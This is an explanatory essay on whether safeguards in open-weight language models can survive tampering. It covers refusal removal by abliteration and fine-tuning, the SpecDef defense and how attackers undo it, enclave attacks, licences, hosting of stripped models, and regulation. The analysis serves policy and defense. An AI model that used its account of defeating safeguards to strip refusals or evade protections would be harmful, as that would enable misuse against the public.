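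No safeguard in the weights can make misuse impossible, because an attacker can change every parameter, and some setting of them almost certainly produces an equally capable model that never refuses. But the attacker still has to find that setting among all the possible values of billions of parameters. For refusal, the search has proved easy, because most of what an attacker needs is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The search may be much harder for an ability that the model never learned.

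Unlimited attempts help when success is partly a matter of luck. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. At $50 per attempt, a success costs $5,000 on average. Repetition doesn't help if every attempt fails for the same reason. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced attackers. This objection is fair for the very largest models, but gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor, and Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

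(An attacker also has to recognize success. Anyone can see that a model has stopped refusing, but a novice may not be able to tell a correct answer about a pathogen from a confident mistake.)

Developers can't update the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a safeguard has to withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet. Llama-2, for example, was already public when Arditi and colleagues described directional ablation. I think the usual reply is right that a temporary safeguard can still be worth having, such as when it holds until software companies have fixed the flaws a model could exploit. But no test before release can measure how long someone will take to invent a new attack, so a developer can't plan around the delay.

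The last premise, that one success is enough, depends on the attacker sharing the result. A government weapons program would probably keep its altered copy to itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Sharing is common at least for models with refusal removed, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of these abliterated models.

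These objections weaken the conclusion, although they don't show that an unbreakable safeguard is possible. The premises establish only that someone can eventually remove any safeguard, not that removing it is cheap. Security usually works by making attacks expensive, and a safeguard that cost $1 million to remove would stop nearly every individual.

If one group spends that $1 million and publishes the altered model, and 10,000 people use it, the cost comes to $100 each. Removing a safeguard therefore has to be too expensive for the richest attacker who would publish the result, which is a much higher standard than being too expensive for a typical attacker.

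### The cost of starting over

Suppose an organization has the staff, data and computers to train a comparable model from scratch. It can include whatever dangerous text it likes and skip refusal training. No safeguard in someone else's weights affects it, because it never uses those weights. For any attacker, then,

$$C_{\text{misuse}} = \min\big(C_{\text{remove}},\ C_{\text{start over}}\big)$$

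where $C_{\text{remove}}$ is the cost of removing the safeguard. Even a perfect safeguard can only raise the cost of misuse to the cost of starting over.

That would still be a large improvement. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour comes to $4.2 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Retraining one of the Deep Ignorance models on the subject its developers had filtered out costs about $50. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but a gap of more than 80,000 times leaves a lot of room for better defenses.

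The most a safeguard can add to an attacker's costs is often less than the price of training a whole new model, because the attacker may want only one dangerous ability. They can also train a new model on the protected model's answers (distillation) or start from a different open-weight model with weaker safeguards. If a comparable model without safeguards is free to download, protecting this one makes misuse almost no harder. A developer's safeguards are therefore more useful when other developers have them too.

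### Making fine-tuning diverge

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati and colleagues ask how much harder a developer can make it to remove a safeguard by fine-tuning. They exclude attackers with the resources to train from scratch or distill the model. They start from the premise that training speed depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change.

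A loss with a single weight $w$ is enough to see why:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w - w^{*})^2, \qquad w_{t+1} - w^{*} = (1 - \eta\lambda)(w_t - w^{*})$$

Here $w^{*}$ is the value the attacker wants, $\lambda$ is the curvature and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step multiplies the weight's signed distance from $w^{*}$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the weight approaches $w^{*}$ only if $\eta < 2/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a distance of 4 shrinks to 2 and then to 1. If the developer raises the curvature to 10 and the attacker keeps the same step size, each step multiplies the distance by −4, so it goes from 4 to −16 to 64 and training diverges.

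The attacker can respond with smaller steps. With one weight this works however high the curvature is, because $\eta = 1/\lambda$ reaches the target in a single step. A real model has many directions with different curvatures, and a step size small enough for the steepest may make progress in the others too slow to be useful. If one direction has a curvature of 1,000,000 and the direction the attacker cares about has a curvature of 1, the step size has to stay below 0.000002. At half that limit, the attacker needs about 693,000 steps to get halfway to the target. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so very small updates may do nothing.

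Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. It greatly enlarges parts of some weight matrices and compensates elsewhere. In the two-weight model with output $abx$, for example, the settings $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(1000, 0.001)$ produce the same outputs. But with squared-error loss and $x$ equal to 1 or −1, the curvature along $b$ is $a^2$, which is 1 for the first setting and 1,000,000 for the second.

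#### How well it works

The researchers applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the biology score above 60% within about 120 steps at every learning rate they tried. With the enlarged parts multiplied by 10,000, every run diverged within about 20 steps and the score stayed around or below chance. They counted a run as diverged once the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. The same multiplier also stopped fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b, the largest model in the tests. Scores on ordinary ability tests changed by about a point at most, even at far higher multipliers.

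Three optimizers that account for curvature when choosing each step did better in some settings, but all three diverged once the multiplier was high enough.

A multiplier that is too small can speed up the training it is meant to prevent. With a multiplier of 1,000, gpt-oss-20b averaged 67% after about 16 steps at one learning rate, while the unprotected model took 580 steps to pass 60%. Higher curvature also means larger gradients, which speed up training as long as it stays stable. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop than relearning biology. Some runs on the 8B Llama model still succeeded at a multiplier of 10,000, and it took 1,000,000 to make them all diverge.

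SpecDef's biggest drawback is that it blocks all fine-tuning, harmless or not. Many people download open weights to adapt them to a language or a profession, which SpecDef would also prevent. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can slow training on only some kinds of data.

### The limit theorem

The paper also proves that an attacker who understands this kind of defense can undo it. Let $M$ be the largest singular value among the model's weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which any of them can stretch a vector. SpecDef works by making $M$ very large. According to the theorem, an attacker willing to train a model $k$ times as large can reduce $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ without changing what the model does.

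This trade-off favors the attacker. Suppose fine-tuning works as long as $M$ is no more than 100. If the developer sets $M$ to a million, the attacker needs a model 3 times the original size, since $(10^6)^{1/3} = 100$. If the developer raises $M$ to $10^{12}$, the attacker needs a model 6 times the original size. The developer has to square $M$ to double the size of the model the attacker needs.

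Rosati and colleagues checked this on a model that had 360 million parameters before they protected it. As the multiplier rose from 100,000 to 10 million, the model size needed to undo the defense rose from about 4 to about 10 times that of the protected model. At the top of that range, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which would hardly stop a determined attacker. On the 8B Llama model, they had only enough computing power to test the attack against a single protected layer. They also acknowledge that SpecDef in its plain form is easier to undo than the theorem suggests, because it does not hide its changes.

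#### What the theorem rules out

The result applies to more than SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same. The proof assumes that the training data has a maximum size, and that the nonlinear parts of the network can't magnify small changes without limit or have slopes that change arbitrarily fast. Extending the result to transformers requires some further technical conditions. All these conditions seem reasonable for real language models.

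So the theorem rules out security guarantees based on high curvature alone. Rosati and colleagues extend this to any method that protects a model only by slowing down training. That broader claim depends on rejecting two other ways a developer could try to slow it, which are leaving the weights somewhere that training can't escape from and moving them far away from any harmful solution. They reject both based on earlier research, which is good evidence but not a proof.

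SpecDef may still be useful when nobody is trying to defeat it. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which a customer might remove safeguards by accident, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. In the safety regime, a model that resists retraining could prevent such accidents. It would also deter attackers with little money or skill, at least until someone published an altered copy.

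The theorem doesn't cover defenses that work in some other way, such as keeping knowledge out of the model. But Rosati and colleagues showed in October 2026 that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow recovery.

### Attacks that never train the model

Slowing training doesn't stop directional ablation, which involves no training and doesn't depend on step size or the curvature of the loss. SpecDef also preserves the outputs of each protected part of the model, so an attacker measures the same averages, calculates the same $\hat r$, and gets the same result from removing it as they would without the defense. Rosati and colleagues didn't test abliteration, and they say their work doesn't address attacks made while the model runs.

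A developer could combine SpecDef with a defense against direction removal, such as INSEP. INSEP resists abliteration but left harmful fine-tuning as effective as before, so the two would at least cover different attacks. TAR gave some protection against both, but made the model much less capable. Nobody seems to have tested SpecDef and INSEP together. The combination would only be as strong as the weaker of the two defenses, since an attacker can choose the easier attack.

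### Withholding something from the attacker

The general argument assumes that the attacker has complete access, so the obvious response is to restrict that access. Rosati and colleagues suggest that real guarantees might come from traditional security tools, including hardware that can prove what software it is running and encryption that reveals only the result of an approved computation.

A scheme that hides the weights must also hide the activations, because an attacker who ablates a direction at run time needs only the activation $h$ and the direction $\hat r$. If the scheme scrambles the weights but still computes a readable residual stream on the user's machine, the attacker can remove refusal as easily as before.

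#### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that an enclave has encryption keys built into the hardware, encrypts whatever leaves the processor, and isolates the model from other software on the machine. It can also prove to a remote party that it is genuine and running the expected code, a process called attestation. A developer could send the key that decrypts a model's weights only to enclaves that pass this check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such hardware can already provide, or nearly provide, several of the controls needed to govern AI models.

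Keeping the weights disguised may be a bigger problem than speed. *Amulet* (2025) describes a design that does most of its computation on disguised weights outside the enclave and takes at most 4.8 times as long as running the model unprotected. But *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) tested several ways of disguising weights and found that they gave almost no more protection than if an attacker had full access.

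The more serious problem is that the attacker owns the computer. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, a cheap physical attack that defeats the latest enclaves from the major chipmakers. They also showed that keys obtained this way can compromise Nvidia's protections for AI processors, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system, which would be hard for an intruder in a data center to get, but someone running a model on their own machine already has both.

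AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for its enclave technology. Intel took the same position on scope in its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly this kind of physical access. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware normally has that access.

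*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) proposes tying a model to particular hardware to make using it elsewhere inconvenient, a more modest goal than making it impossible.

#### Partly withheld weights

In split deployment, the developer publishes most of the model and keeps some layers on its own server. The user's computer has to contact the server for every token, which adds delay. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model, and that it is not well understood how the difficulty grows with the size of the private portion. The user can also still read and change the activations in the published layers.

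Alternatively, a developer can publish all the layers but encrypt or transform some of the weights. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of the model and keeps the keys in secure hardware. It claims only practical resistance to certain attempts to recover the weights, and does not cover physical attacks or leaked keys.

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what a secure weight release scheme should achieve. It also shows how to recover the original weights from TaylorMLP, a scheme that publishes transformed weights that give the same answers up to eight times more slowly. The definitions are useful partly because they separate goals that are easy to confuse. For example, a scheme might prevent anyone from recovering the exact original weights and still let an attacker build an efficient substitute.

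#### Cryptography

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Most research uses it to protect the user. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) encrypt the prompt while the server keeps the weights unencrypted, and they say explicitly that their system doesn't protect the weights.

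Casper and colleagues describe how a developer could use the same tool for a model release, by publishing encrypted weights and keeping the ability to encrypt inputs for them. They doubted that this was practical because existing systems could handle only tens of millions of parameters. Fan and colleagues have since passed that limit, processing a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 366 seconds on one H100 processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a prompt with 128 private tokens to 94.5 seconds, or 25.3 seconds on eight processors.

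Those times are for reading a prompt, and writing an answer under encryption is far slower. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports 544 seconds per generated token with GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. For Llama-3-8B, it projects 0.44 hours per token for the most expensive operation alone, so that operation would take almost two days for a 100-token answer. Encrypting the weights as well would probably slow decoding further, because the systems for Llama save work by multiplying encrypted activations by unencrypted weights.

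Program obfuscation would suit open release better, if it worked. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the ideal as a program that anyone can run but that reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. A user could run such a model offline and without a special chip, and an attacker would find no usable activations. The attacker could still try unlimited prompts or train another model on the answers.

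#### Does it still count as open?

The table compares each proposal with the usual definition of an open-weight model, assuming the proposal works as intended.

| Proposal | What the user doesn't get | Runs without the developer? | Can the user modify the whole model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Readable weights and activations | Yes, once approved hardware has the key | Only as the developer allows |
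| Split deployment | Some of the layers | No | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Readable weights and the key | No | No |
| Obfuscated program | Readable weights and activations | Yes | No |

None of them qualifies as an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues likewise say that split deployment, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption are not open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently. Enclaves and obfuscated programs could preserve some benefits of open weights, such as letting people keep private data on their own machines. But researchers could no longer study the model's internals, and nobody could freely adapt it.

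Casper and colleagues see these methods mainly as intermediate steps that would let a developer watch how people use a model before publishing it in full. A developer who learned that the model was dangerous could then withhold the full release. Publishing the model in full would give attackers everything the earlier stages had kept from them.

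## Licences, hosting rules and release decisions

A developer who publishes a model in full gives up technical control of it but can still set legal conditions. A licence gives other people permission to copy, change and share the weights, usually on certain terms. The model runs the same way whether or not the user follows those terms, so a licence only influences people who expect trouble for breaking it.

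### How a licence binds people

Licences for open weights draw on software licences, which rest on copyright. The owner of a copyrighted work can stop others from copying it, and a licence gives permission to anyone who follows its terms. Someone who breaks the terms can lose that permission, and if they keep copying or sharing the work, the owner can sue them or ask a website to take their copy down.

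To do any of this, the developer has to notice the breach, identify who is responsible, and bring a claim in a court with jurisdiction over them. This is realistic when a company sells a product built on the model, but much less so when an anonymous account uploads an edited copy. The developer will probably never learn of a person who edits the model at home and tells nobody.

It is also unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, because a training process, not a human author, sets the numbers. If copyright doesn't cover them, a licence is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party without agreeing to its terms.

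### What the terms allow

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which allow almost any use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy. Meta writes its own licences for the Llama models, and each includes an acceptable use policy. Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, allow free copying but forbid specific uses. BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote an early one for its language model BLOOM in 2022.

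| Licence | Misuse | Removing safeguards | Sharing a modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No restriction | No restriction | Keep the copyright and permission notice |
| Apache 2.0 | No restriction | No restriction | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files |
| Llama 3.2 | Forbids uses such as terrorism, weapons and malware | Forbids deliberately removing safety measures | Include the licence, credit Llama and begin the new model's name with "Llama" |
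| BLOOM RAIL | Forbids a list of uses, including illegal ones, harassment and medical advice | No specific ban | Pass the same use restrictions on to recipients |

Someone who abliterates gpt-oss and publishes the result is therefore within the terms of Apache 2.0, provided they keep the notices and mark the changes. Doing the same to Llama 3.2 breaks Meta's policy even if nobody ever asks the edited model for anything harmful. The BLOOM licence falls in between. It treats any model made from the original's weights or activations as a derivative, so a tampered copy stays under the same use restrictions, but the tampering itself is allowed. (It also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", which means little when the model is running on a stranger's computer.)

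The Open Source Definition, the usual standard for software, doesn't let a licence exclude particular fields of use, so a licence that forbids dangerous uses can't meet it. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the terms of Llama 3.2 depart from the definition in several ways, most of which Meta could fix with small changes. The harder problem is that Meta hasn't published the training data, which anyone would need to retrain the model from scratch.

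### Whether people comply

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, citing a May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, concludes that modified copies uploaded to hosting platforms don't reliably keep the original licence terms. This is a serious weakness for licences like BLOOM's, which depend on everyone who shares a copy passing the restrictions on. Someone who downloads a copy with the wrong licence attached could unknowingly break the original terms.

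Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that when companies run open-weight models for other businesses, the legal duties still apply, but customers can't easily see which licence applies. This is a commentator's argument, not a measurement of how many companies break the terms.

Developers sometimes enforce their rights. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a tool for downloading them, though the weights had already spread. There seems to be no public case of a developer suing someone for removing a model's refusals. Licences may still have an effect, since a company that obeys the terms leaves no court record. But the main worry is people who intend harm. Someone planning to write ransomware already risks prison, so the added risk of a claim from Meta is unlikely to deter them.

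### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can do something a licence can't, which is delete the file. The most important platform is Hugging Face, where more than 18 million people share over 3 million models, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the platform for $12.9 billion. He promises that it will go on supporting open-weight models from every developer. (Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run them, so it has a commercial interest in keeping that promise.)

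In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* for the publication Transformer. That is about 0.2% of the models on the site. WYSU gave a figure of 6,000 for May, but that count covered only abliterated models, so the difference isn't reliable evidence of growth. A count of tags also misses altered models that nobody labeled, and it doesn't measure how many people use altered models.

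Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It doesn't clearly forbid models without refusals, so most of the 6,500 can stay. Hugging Face could still remove them, because the policy lets it take down content or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived and annotated copy from August 2026. Another clause lets it moderate further kinds of content as machine learning changes, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria for doing so.

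Much depends on what "designed" means. In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not others. If it removed the model because of the advertising, an uploader can comply by rewriting the description, without making the file any less useful to a hacker.

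GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy forbids AI projects designed for making child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges a project in context, including how its owner has configured and marketed it. This rule is similarly hard to apply to a model that answers every request, because its maker can truthfully point to harmless uses.

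Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey and a critic of the current practice, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves but that offering stripped models to everyone is a different matter. Andy Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction led to abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn". Woodward's distinction seems right, because most users can't alter a model and removing the ready-made copies would put a real obstacle in their way.

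How long that obstacle lasts depends on whether copies appear elsewhere. When the image-model platform Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users organized to save the models by reuploading them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given uploaders notice before deleting anything, which made the reuploading easier. A platform that removed abliterated models without warning might do better, though anyone who had already downloaded one could still upload it elsewhere.

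### Companies that run the models

People can now use an altered model without downloading it. At the end of August 2026, a California startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). Services like this sell hosted access, so customers don't need technical skill or special hardware.

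The hardware matters more as models grow. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs 18 processors with 80 GB of memory each, so hardly anyone can run it at home. Most people who want a model of this size without refusals will have to rent it from an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers. Unlike the original developer, the provider can close a customer's account and see how much the customer uses.

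Tech Against Terrorism, which works to keep terrorists from exploiting technology, wants these providers to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. It bases its case partly on a pilot study of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The researchers sent each request once, without attempting a jailbreak, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. They judged that about a third gave real help with terrorism beyond what a web search would. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse in the organization's catalog, and two altered models are too few for a general estimate, but the result is consistent with the high attack success rates in other studies.

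Customer checks would not reach people who run a smaller model themselves, and a provider in a country with lax rules could skip them. They are still one of the more practical proposals, because the largest models are the most dangerous without their safeguards and the hardest to run privately.

Tech Against Terrorism also wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before an open release and to publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, it argues, the developer should control the release or cancel it. The organization says it knows of no major open-weight release with a published test like this, but that overlooks OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Such a test is informative mainly because it shows what the model can do without its refusals, since it is already fairly predictable that someone can remove them.

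### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for following copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights along with information on architecture and use, is exempt from the first two requirements but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

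The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

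A rough calculation shows where gpt-oss-120b falls. OpenAI reported 2.1 million processor-hours of training. If each processor carried out $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed in a common number format, the total is

$$2.1\times10^{6} \times 3600 \times 4\times10^{14} \approx 3\times10^{24}$$

That is less than a third of the threshold. On this estimate, a model with the abilities of gpt-oss can qualify for the open-source exemption, and the Act then requires no tampering test. The threshold is based on training compute, which is only loosely related to what a copy can do once its safeguards are removed.

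A model's licence also affects how much relief its developer gets under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with restrictions that depend on a company's number of users. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence doesn't qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Because of this user limit, and not because it forbids people to remove safeguards, Meta gets less relief than a company whose qualifying licence allows their removal.

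The Commission also recognizes a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, providers of models with systemic risk should make their safeguards robust to attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, taking into account how they release the model. No safeguard built into downloadable weights has clearly met that standard. A developer who signed the code and wanted to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk would probably have to argue that the model was acceptably safe without its refusals.

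The rules do little about people who strip the safeguards from a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model, which for gpt-oss-120b would be about 700,000 processor-hours. Abliteration needs almost no computing power, so under this test someone who abliterates a model takes on no duties, even if the modified copy is much more dangerous.

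### The voluntary US review

The United States has no comparable federal law. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), calls for a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that its review provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before a developer publishes a model.

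The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that is unusually good at biology but poor at hacking does not meet it. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use a tampered model, whatever its licence allows.

The order never mentions open weights. Officials set out the details in a separate framework, which they finalized in August but did not publish (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026), reported from Taipei the same day, describes the exemption as covering open-weight models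 made by US companies. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown to the public. An exemption therefore looks likely, but no official text confirms it.

The review's capability threshold already excludes weak models of every kind, so the fact that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones is a weak reason to exempt them separately. An exemption would affect only open-weight models strong enough to cross the threshold. A check before release matters most for those models because nobody can recall them afterward. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but rejecting their exemption from risk requirements.

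Including open-weight models in a voluntary American review would have a limited effect for now, since the strongest ones come from Chinese companies that have little reason to take part. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and warn people about the risks of a downloaded model.

### The case for publishing weights

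Researchers learned much of what they know about refusal directions from models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose weights they could download. The same access let outside groups find that published defenses such as TAR were weaker than their designers had reported. A hosted model can have the same flaws, but outsiders would have much more trouble finding them or checking the developer's claims.

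The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists other benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a small company can build on a strong model without paying to train one. People can adapt a model to a language that a large developer has ignored. Security teams can run a model on their own systems to look for flaws, without depending on a provider that might refuse the request or withdraw access.

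The main drawbacks of releasing model weights are that release is irreversible and use goes unmonitored. A flaw in one popular model can also persist in thousands of products. These drawbacks become more serious as models become more capable, but even fairly modest models offer benefits such as privacy and local adaptation. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for models that would add little danger with their safeguards removed, which includes most models.

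### Marginal risk

Whether a stripped version adds danger is a question of marginal risk, which OpenAI considered for gpt-oss. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examine the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In simplified form,

$$\Delta R = R(T \cup \{M\}) - R(T)$$

where $T$ is the set of tools people already have, $M$ is the new model together with anything someone could make from it, and $R$ is the expected harm. The tools in $T$ include search engines, closed models and earlier open-weight releases.

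Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating how much risk open models add. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, and identifies the defenses already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much risk open models add, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had omitted some, often the comparison with existing tools. For example, researchers might show that a model can write a convincing phishing email but not examine whether criminals could already produce such emails without it.

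In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, compliance across 27 models rose from 17% to 42% when the person asking claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose. Someone willing to lie could already get a good deal of help from models with their safeguards intact, so using a model that always refuses as the only baseline would exaggerate the effect of removing them.

Wallace and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. If each of ten releases is 5% more dangerous than the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the last model is 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the series ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A fixed reference date would serve the same purpose, because earlier releases would no longer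 raise the baseline.

### Staged release and tests before it

Staged release means widening access step by step. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. (This account comes from the framework that Z.AI helped to write.)

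The stages gave defenders some time, but the protection ended with the last one. The startup launched its stripped version by the end of the same month. According to Stokel-Walker, the AI developer Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and that, with its restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test. Staging helps most when people use the time to fix what the model could attack. The Firefox attacks showed that the stages must last long enough for developers to write updates and for users to install them.

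Tests before release should tell the developer whether to take the last step at all. The framework recommends simulating the full range of tampering, including fine-tuning, steering and direct edits to the weights, and giving auditors complete access to the model. It then sorts models into three zones:

- Green: the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even for versions with the safeguards removed.
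- Yellow: the developer restricts or stages access.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

Refusals that an attacker can remove do not count towards the condition for green, so a developer has to show that the model is too limited to do serious harm or that it adds little to what people already have. For some subjects, filtering the training data can help limit the model in this way. However, the framework is voluntary, and developers judge for themselves where a model falls while competitors publish new models every few weeks.

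### Who each measure stops

The measures work on different people, and some of them stop nobody directly.

| Measure | Most likely to stop | Unlikely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Companies with a name and assets | Anonymous uploaders, private users, criminals |
| Removal by a hosting platform | Ordinary users who need a ready-made copy | Anyone who can edit the weights or find another copy |
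| Checks by inference providers | People without the hardware for a large model | Groups with their own servers, customers of a careless provider |
| Staged release | Most attackers, until the final stage | Anyone, once the weights are public |
| Tampering test before release | Nobody, unless the developer acts on the result | Everyone, if the developer publishes anyway |
| Keeping the weights private | Anyone who needs this particular model's weights | Those who can steal them, train a rival, or use a similar open-weight model |

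A professional team that wants to remove the safeguards from a published model can get past every measure that applies after release. It can edit the weights itself, run the result on rented or private servers, and ignore the licence. Platform rules and checks by providers can still limit how many other people use the team's copy. That limit matters for crimes such as fraud, where harm grows with the number of offenders, but much less for a biological attack, where one capable group could be enough.
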